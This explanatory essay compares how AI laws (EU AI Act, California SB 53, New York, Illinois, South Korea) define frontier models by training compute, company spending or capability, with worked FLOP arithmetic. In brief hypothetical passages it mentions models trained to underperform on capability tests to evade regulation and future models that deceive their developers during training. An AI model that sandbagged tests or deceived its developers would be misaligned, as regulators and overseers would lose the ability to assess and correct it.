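# Which AI regulations depend on how AI is built today

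## What current AI rules assume about how AI is built

Laws on artificial intelligence can regulate how people use a system or how developers build it. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, for example, covers any program that sorts job applicants, however it works. Since 2023, lawmakers have also written many rules about how AI is built. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules that identify the most capable general-purpose AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Several of these laws also require developers to protect the file that holds a trained model, and a separate Californian rule requires them to publicly describe their training data.

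Some AI regulations depend on technical premises, which are facts about today's methods that must be true for a rule to work. For example, a law that applies only to very large training runs will not cover dangerous models if developers learn to build them with small ones. Lawmakers seldom state these premises. They are implicit in the definitions and thresholds, and finding them takes some knowledge of how developers build and run models.

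### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In 2026, frontier models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. A network's parameters, or weights, determine what it does with its input. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals between artificial neurons. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which are random before training, so the output at that stage is gibberish.

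Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a vast amount of text, usually with code and images, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The resulting model predicts text very well and has learned a lot of grammar, facts and programming, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

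In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further on examples of good answers. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. It was once a small final step, but it now accounts for much of what the best models can do.

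Training leaves the developer with a file of the model's parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model without paying for its training. Running it is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. The model produces its reply to a request one token at a time. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a user can get a better answer by using more inference compute, without changing the weights.

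### The arithmetic behind the thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for the number of operations a chip performs per second, and the two are easy to confuse. CSIS, for example, describes the legal thresholds as operations "per second", which would make them measures of a computer's speed rather than of the total operations used in training.

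Nobody counts the operations one by one. For the network design that almost all large language models share, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

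Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

On 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this run would last about 35 days. It would use just over 10^25 operations, the threshold above which European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". With 8 trillion tokens, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, although the two models would probably perform similarly. The developer could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in American and Korean law, by training a model with 600 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens.

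Inference takes far less compute per token than training, because it doesn't update the model's parameters. It takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces. The model would have to produce 30 trillion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute. None of the legal thresholds includes inference compute.

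The rule of thumb becomes less accurate as training gets more complicated. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count in the formula. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, which adds compute that the factor of six leaves out. Providers close to a compute threshold therefore need to know what to include, and the European Commission (2025) covers training compute in a separate annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models.

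### Four levers and their premises

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. California's SB 53 is typical. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The central assumption is that a model's ability follows its training compute closely enough for compute to stand in for ability. The rule also depends on the decisive computation happening in training rather than while the model answers queries, and on low-compute shortcuts, such as training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, continuing to produce weaker models. California's legislators had some doubt about these assumptions and warned in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic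 risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

Some rules require developers to tell a government about large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this above 10^26 operations, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar EU rule is in force, and it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the provider can expect that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the reasoning that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so the provider can forecast the total. This assumes that a training run is a single event with a start and a size known in advance.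 If a developer improves a model a little every week, there is no obvious date for a notification.

Rules on weight security assume that a model's dangerous abilities are contained in a file of weights, that the file is stored in only a few places, and that securing it keeps others from getting those abilities. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by outsiders or by their own staff. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found security measures in all but one, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. The SB 53 requirement is limited to unreleased weights. Once a company has put its weights online for anyone to download, as many do, it can no longer control who has them.

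Training-data records state what a model learned from and where that material came from. California already required such records before SB 53. According to the legislative digest that CalMatters hosts, a developer must post documentation about the training data of any generative AI system it has released to Californians since the start of 2022. The duty has no compute threshold, so it applies to small developers as well as large ones. It depends on the developer knowing what data the model was trained on, and it works best when that data is a fixed collection that existed before training and came from named sources. Text that another model wrote fits such a record poorly, and so do the practice attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

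### The compute lines now in law

Of the four levers, compute thresholds have the widest effect because they often decide who owes the other duties. The table lists the thresholds that legislators had enacted by December 2026. Two are not yet in effect. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, and 2028 for many of its duties. South Korea also belongs in the table because its AI Basic Act has used a compute threshold since January 2026.

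| Law | Training compute | Further test | Main duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | Generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | As above |
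| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Cutting-edge technology and a likely broad impact on fundamental rights | Risk assessment and management, with results to the ministry | January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework | January 2026 |
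| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The three American definitions are nearly identical. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's wording, including the sentence that counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the compute total. The European guidelines also set a test for companies that adapt somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's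 duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute, as The Stack reported when the guidelines came out in July 2025. For the model in the worked example, a third is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use to adapt a model.

Counts by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, show how much the choice of compute threshold matters. In July 2025 it had identified at least 201 models at or above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. By May 2026, CSIS reports, it tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). These are outside estimates, and developers often don't publish their figures, so the counts at the top are better read as minimums. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it and assess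 its risks under the EU AI Act, but has no obligations for that model under California's SB 53.

European and American law also give the compute threshold different legal weight. In California, a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer cannot contest that by showing that the model is weak. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission may also designate a model as a systemic risk by its own decision, and CSIS notes that this power extends to models below the threshold. European officials can therefore correct individual cases where compute doesn't match ability, though they have to argue about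 each one. The outcome matters to providers because the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act shows that a compute threshold can matter little when a law combines it with other criteria. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three criteria that a model must meet together: 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model met all three, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 had passed 10^26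 FLOP almost a year earlier, in February 2025. Officials may have counted compute differently, but more likely they judged that Grok 3 did not meet the two vaguer criteria. Whether a model met the criteria had little practical effect in the first year anyway. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period in which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines, and the fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000.

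### Three questions for every lever

A hypothetical motorcycle law shows how a rule's premise can fail. Suppose the law requires a full licence to ride any motorcycle with an engine above 125 cubic centimetres. The legislators were worried about power, because powerful motorcycles kill inexperienced riders, but they used engine size because an inspector can read it off the registration papers.

The rule depends on power rising with engine size. As long as it does, regulators can measure engine size instead of power, which is harder to measure.

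When the fact behind a rule changes, the rule can miss its targets, cover too much or become impossible to apply. All three can happen with this law, which requires a full licence for motorcycles over 125 cc. If a manufacturer tunes a 120 cc engine until it outruns larger machines, a novice may still ride it. The rule is then under-inclusive, meaning it misses something it was meant to cover. It is over-inclusive when it covers something it was not meant to cover, such as a weak old 200 cc machine that still requires the full licence. An electric motorcycle has no cylinders and therefore no engine size, so the inspector has nothing to compare with the 125 cc limit.

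How far officials can repair the rule without a new statute depends on what the law lets them change. If a minister can change the number, lowering it to 100 cc would cover the tuned engine, but also many harmless machines. No engine-size limit would cover the electric motorcycle, so someone would need the authority to change what the inspector measures. The EU's actual licence for light motorcycles limits power to 11 kilowatts as well as engine size to 125 cc, and the power limit applies to electric motors too.

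A fixed compute threshold can cover models that pose no catastrophic risk while missing risky ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank that wants a definition based on capabilities, calls the first error a "compliance tax" on developers and warns that the second leaves risky systems outside the rules written for them. Better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so capable models fall below the threshold. Growing training budgets also push more models above it. Epoch AI's projections, which the Center cites, put roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lowering the threshold to catch capable models that use less compute would also cover more models that pose no catastrophic risk.

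The laws differ in how they can be updated. The European Commission may amend its thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

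## The case for keeping training compute as the first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that any fixed number will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They defend the threshold only as a way to choose which models someone should examine closely. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) adapt it to the EU AI Act in a study with the same main title for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Institute for Law and AI published a legal version, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Heim co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

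### The steps of the argument

Training a model with more compute usually makes it more capable. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reached lower loss. Capability usually rises as loss falls, but less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores suddenly improved at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Such jumps give regulators a reason to watch the largest runs, because nobody knows in advance what capabilities a larger run will produce.

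More ability then tends to mean more risk, since people can misuse a capable model for worse things and will rely on it more. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore describe a chain from compute to loss to ability to risk, with an imperfect correlation at each link. As an invented example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and the rest of their case is about its practical advantages.

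Developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it, and the EU's notification rule also relies on this. A regulator can therefore require strong security before the weights exist, which a rule based on test results can't do because there is nothing to test until the model has been trained.

Compute is also cheap to count. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, a developer can work from the hardware:

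training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

For the 35-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier, this gives the same total as the parameter formula. But when Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 real estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). An error of that size matters only for a model close to a threshold, since the thresholds now in law are at least ten times apart.

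Outsiders can check the hardware figure without seeing the model's design or data. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they hold most of the information needed. Checking is harder in practice, because some developers own their chips and the AI Act may not let officials demand data from cloud companies. Erben and colleagues say the Act is unclear on this point, and they expect thorough verification to need new law or international agreements.

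A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. Those figures assume a low rental price and cover only the final run, not staff or experiments. The protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and at that pace the $7 million run would cost less than $2 million after four years.

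David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited this problem in November 2026 when he opposed a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for federal legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs of such a rule more easily than small ones. The leading models were by then near 10^27 FLOPs. His is a good objection to a threshold of 10^25, but it leaves open whether a higher one would be acceptable.

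### Choosing which models to test

Training compute can work as a first filter even if it doesn't correlate closely with risk. Suppose developers release 300 general-purpose models in a year, five of which could help someone make a biological weapon, and experts need weeks to test each model. If all five are among the twenty that took the most compute, testing those twenty finds them, and the only drawback is the time spent testing the other fifteen. But if one of the five took very little compute, nobody tests it, however good the tests are, which is a worse mistake than testing a model unnecessarily.

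This is why Heim and Koessler want the legal duties to depend on how good the measure is. A crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and provisional, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Whether the developer must take expensive precautions should then depend on the test results. A few precautions, such as protecting the model's weights, can start at the compute threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show that the model is safe. Heim and Koessler see the EU provider's right to contest its classification as an example of this approach. California's law gives developers no such right, but it mostly requires publication and reporting, which are the kind of lighter duties Heim and Koessler would attach to a crude measure.

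Other regulators already use size as a first filter. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. Having that many users is a reason to check a platform, not evidence that it is harmful. Heim and Koessler also would not base most AI law on compute. Even a small model can discriminate in hiring or infringe copyright.

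Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, defends the filter against California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had recently questioned whether a threshold should rest on computation or on a system's actual risks. The essay replies that assessing actual risks means running dangerous-capability tests, and that without a filter every new model would need them. Startups would then pay for thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no such risk. The essay limits its claim to dangers that no model yet presents. It predicts that these will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so testing those models would warn governments before smaller models catch up. The dispute continued in June 2026, when Yo Shavit defended FLOP thresholds against Joshua Achiam, both of whom have worked at OpenAI.

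### Rival measures

The table gives part of Heim and Koessler's ratings of possible measures. They describe their assessment as a first pass, and it rests more on judgement than on measurement. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | When known |
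|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Before training |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release, never before training |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | After training, before release |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | After training, before release |
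| Direct risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Before training |

Training compute correlates only moderately with risk, but it is a better first filter than the alternatives because it is easy to measure, hard to evade and known early. A regulator who cared less about early information might well choose a different filter.

The number of users helps in estimating the harm from accidents, since a fault in a popular model affects more people, but it is little help with a model that thieves steal before its release or that a small group uses for an attack. Developers also can only guess at the number until the model is already in use.

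Parameter count is known early enough to serve as a first filter, but it doesn't reflect how much data a model is trained on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training it on 1 trillion, and the longer training would normally make it much more capable. Developers can also change the count without changing the model's ability much, either by adding parameters that are used only for some tokens or by removing parameters that contribute little to a finished model.

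Spending on training is a stronger alternative to compute. Transformer rejects it as less correlated with performance than compute is, but gives no figures, and the gap can't be very large if compute is as good a guide to cost as its supporters say. In practice, two companies can pay different amounts for the same run, because one gets discounts or uses its chips more efficiently. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by valuing the compute at average market prices for cloud services, which makes spending little more than compute multiplied by a price. Developers can estimate spending before training, though the final bill comes later.

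Benchmark scores and other capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they are unreliable. A small change in a prompt can change the result, and a model may have seen the test questions during training. A developer that wants to stay outside a law can choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. The tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Developers also get the results only after they have paid for training, so they can't be sure beforehand whether the law will apply to them. Heim and Koessler would use these tests as a second stage, on the models that the compute threshold selects. Effective compute has some of the same problems, because someone has to choose a performance test to adjust it against.

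### What supporters concede, and their remedies

Heim and Koessler accept that better training methods undermine a fixed threshold, but they give reasons both for and against lowering it. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of ability. But the same improvements let more startups and universities train models at that level, and a lower threshold would bring them all under the law. Society may also learn to defend itself against an ability that was once alarming, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Cheaper chips, by contrast, don't change the ability that a given amount of compute produces, but they let more developers afford that compute. Heim and Koessler criticise the AI Act for listing hardware efficiency as a reason to update the threshold without making this distinction.

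Erben and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma by using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of trying to track a fixed level of ability. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. With leading models near 10^27, that rule would give 10^26 in late 2026. But CSIS reported in May 2026 that about eighteen models were above 10^25 and only three above 10^26, so the existing threshold looks closer to the target. Undisclosed runs above 10^26 could still support the higher figure.

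The other remedy is to combine compute with a second criterion, and the effect depends on whether the law joins them with "or" or "and". An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations or expected to have similar abilities, so it could catch a capable model that took less compute. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz records that legislators replaced the abilities test with a requirement that the compute also cost more than $100 million. That change protected developers who spent less, but the bill no longer covered capable models trained with less compute. A California Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53 describes a $100 million revenue test, also meant to spare startups. The EU took the "or" approach by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

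Specialised models are harder to cover with a training compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Biological tools often need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many laboratories, and Heim and Koessler are unsure that such a threshold makes sense.

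The supporters' largest concession, that regulators should count more than pretraining compute, came within a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, the change would be gradual. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pretraining compute and ability had already weakened, and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which spent roughly 20% of its training compute on post-training. They wanted to count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, and added that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

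### If compute stops tracking ability

The link between training compute and capability can weaken in two ways. If a new method halves the compute needed for every ability and all developers adopt it, a fixed threshold will miss some models as capable as those it used to cover. The models trained with the most compute will still be the most capable, however, so a rule aimed at them will keep working if regulators lower the threshold. The second way is for a developer to get frontier ability from a small training run, by training on a stronger model's outputs or by letting the model reason for longer when it answers. Ranking models by training compute then no longer ranks them by capability, and any threshold low enough to cover that model will also cover many weaker ones.

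Parts of the argument would hold even if compute were useless for predicting what a model can do. Developers could still estimate their compute in advance, and cloud companies could still count chip-hours. Counting would get harder only if training lost its clear boundaries. Large runs would still be expensive, so the threshold would still spare small developers. But it would then mostly identify rich companies, and a law could do that directly with a threshold based on spending or revenue.

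Today, evasion is discouraged because a developer who cuts training compute to stay below the threshold normally ends up with a weaker model. If ability can come from sources other than training compute, developers can avoid the law with little loss of performance, and the threshold rewards them for moving work to wherever the law doesn't count it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this check would fail too, because it exposes false declarations only while compute predicts performance.

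The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is meant for dangerous models that the filter misses. But officials must first learn that such a model is dangerous, and they may have no test results for it because the filter didn't select it.

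## The case for regulating companies or capabilities instead

Some researchers doubted early on that the models trained with the most compute would be the ones that most needed oversight. Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued this at length in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). No model then in use had reached 10^26 operations of training compute, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later proposals to regulate companies or capabilities rest largely on the same objections.

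### Hooker's objection, two years on

Hooker argued that compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B also outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The difference in training compute, which is what a threshold counts, was smaller. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon therefore took only about five times as much compute, but a ranking by compute would still place it above the better model.

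Hooker also argues that a model's ability is only part of its risk. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in danger if the developer trained only one of them to refuse harmful requests. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question because it develops models, and some of Hooker's examples of small models that beat larger ones were Cohere's.

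Events soon supported Hooker's warning that thresholds ignore inference compute, the computation a model uses after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others followed. Pretraining also grew more slowly for a while. Transformer reports that in 2025 companies didn't have enough chips to scale up pretraining while also running the inference and experiments they needed, so OpenAI could release a better reasoning model sooner by doing less pretraining. But a shortage of chips only delays larger training runs and doesn't make them pointless.

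Hooker worried that a threshold set too high would be decorative, but developers have since passed 10^26. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) treats it as obvious, at some level, that bigger models trained with more compute get better, but cautions that getting this result is harder than it sounds. None of this refutes Hooker's essay, because she expected systems to keep growing in the short term, and she has since restated its argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. It does mean that a list of the largest training runs is still a reasonable place to look for the best models.

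Hooker also predicted that a fixed compute threshold would soon be set at the wrong level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. If that happens, regulators will have far more models to examine than the people who set the thresholds had in mind. The known counts in May 2026 were still far lower.

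Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with measures of performance and risk. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. A percentile fixes the share of models that regulators examine, though Hooker says it would also make the number predictable. With 300 new models a year, regulators would examine 15 to 30, and with 3,000 they would examine up to 300, most of which might be harmless. A developer also couldn't know its model's rank before training, because the rank depends partly on what competitors release.

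### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, share many of these complaints but doubt that anyone will find a much better measure of models. They would instead use entity-based regulation, in which a company's features determine whether it has regulatory duties. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

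Supporters of regulating companies expect company features to outlast model features because the industry changes more slowly than its products. OpenAI's o1 suddenly changed what developers could get from a given amount of training compute, but it didn't change which companies could spend a billion dollars a year. Legislators without technical training can also follow company spending more easily than training methods.

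A spending trigger also avoids some awkward questions about what compute to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and they restart failed runs from an earlier copy. They may also let future models keep learning while people use them. A legislator who relies on compute has to decide whether each of these counts. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient network design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold. Someone has to decide whether the law covers the new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but they expect different states to give different ones and developers to exploit the gaps.

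Some dangers also come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer may fail to guard a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together, none of which took much compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the developer could create a serious risk by connecting them.

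Ball and Ramakrishnan cite banking and insurance as precedents, since American regulators apply many rules in those industries according to a firm's size and type. Medicines, by contrast, are approved one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, whereas a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

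Regulating companies instead of models also changes what the law requires of developers. A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found, and report major decisions in between. They leave open how strict the rules should be, with options ranging from publication requirements to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

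California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, partly regulates companies rather than models. Its strictest duties apply to developers that meet its compute and revenue tests, and they include a safety framework that covers company practices as well as models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a model-based trigger with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. But their own trigger is based on research spending, not revenue, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing would meet it without being subject to California's strictest duties.

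### If frontier work gets cheaper

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, for instance by asking who controls them. They add that a sudden split would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

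They find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to companies that spend much less. Suppose a model that can help someone make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to build today, and the cost halves every year. After three years it would cost $125 million, and a company with a research budget of $200 million could build one without reaching the trigger. The trigger would still identify the leaders, who would probably go on spending billions, but not every company that could build a dangerous model.

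Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk, such as models that deceive their developers during training, are likely to appear at those companies first. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". If only a few smaller companies had a particular dangerous ability, regulators could write another company-based rule for them. Beyond that, governments could restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

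Open-weight models make dangerous abilities more likely to spread. A company above the spending trigger must meet the regulatory duties when it publishes a model's weights, but people who download the model and remove its safeguards may spend only a few thousand dollars, too little to reach the trigger. If the company later leaves the AI business, its spending falls below the trigger while copies of the model remain in use. A compute threshold classifies the model the same way no matter who holds it, though the holders may still be hard to find.

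The sample definition also depends on how developers train AI today. It counts spending on models that developers train on "extensive, diverse datasets". A company whose system learned mainly by practising in simulated environments, or from very little data, could argue that its research falls outside the definition. Legislators could fix this by counting all spending aimed at general-purpose AI, however the system learns.

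A fixed dollar figure can also cover too many companies. Inflation gradually lowers the real value of $1 billion, and a wealthy company may spend more than that on models that turn out to be mediocre. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to adjust the figure occasionally, though much less often than a compute threshold. Covering a few large, unsuccessful companies does fairly little harm, since they can afford the paperwork.

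### Defining the frontier by ability

A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured by testing, above which regulatory duties apply. In principle it covers a small company with a dangerous model, because it doesn't depend on how the developer obtained the ability or what it cost. The table applies the three kinds of trigger to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI research spending | 10^26 threshold | $1 billion trigger | Capability trigger |
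|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with a dangerous model | 5 × 10^26 | $8 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Wealthy company with a mediocre model | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory running many small models together | 5 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered if someone tests the models together |
| Start-up that distils a stronger model | 10^24 | $30 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if someone tests the model |

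The EU AI Act already bases its compute threshold on a definition of capability. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the act also allows classification by other technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". A smaller model distilled from a powerful one may therefore still count as a systemic-risk model, even if it falls below the compute threshold.

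The European definition is relative, so its standard rises as the best models improve, without an amendment. But the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. If a model in 2027 can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a model with the same ability in 2030 can too, unless defences have improved. By then, such a model may be well behind the most advanced ones, in which case the definition would exclude it just as the ability became common. Hooker's percentile has the same weakness.

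In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based instead on the capabilities relevant to mass casualties and other catastrophic harms. The agency would consult companies and update the definition regularly. For example, the definition could include the ability to make viruses until vaccines and screening meant that ability was no longer dangerous.

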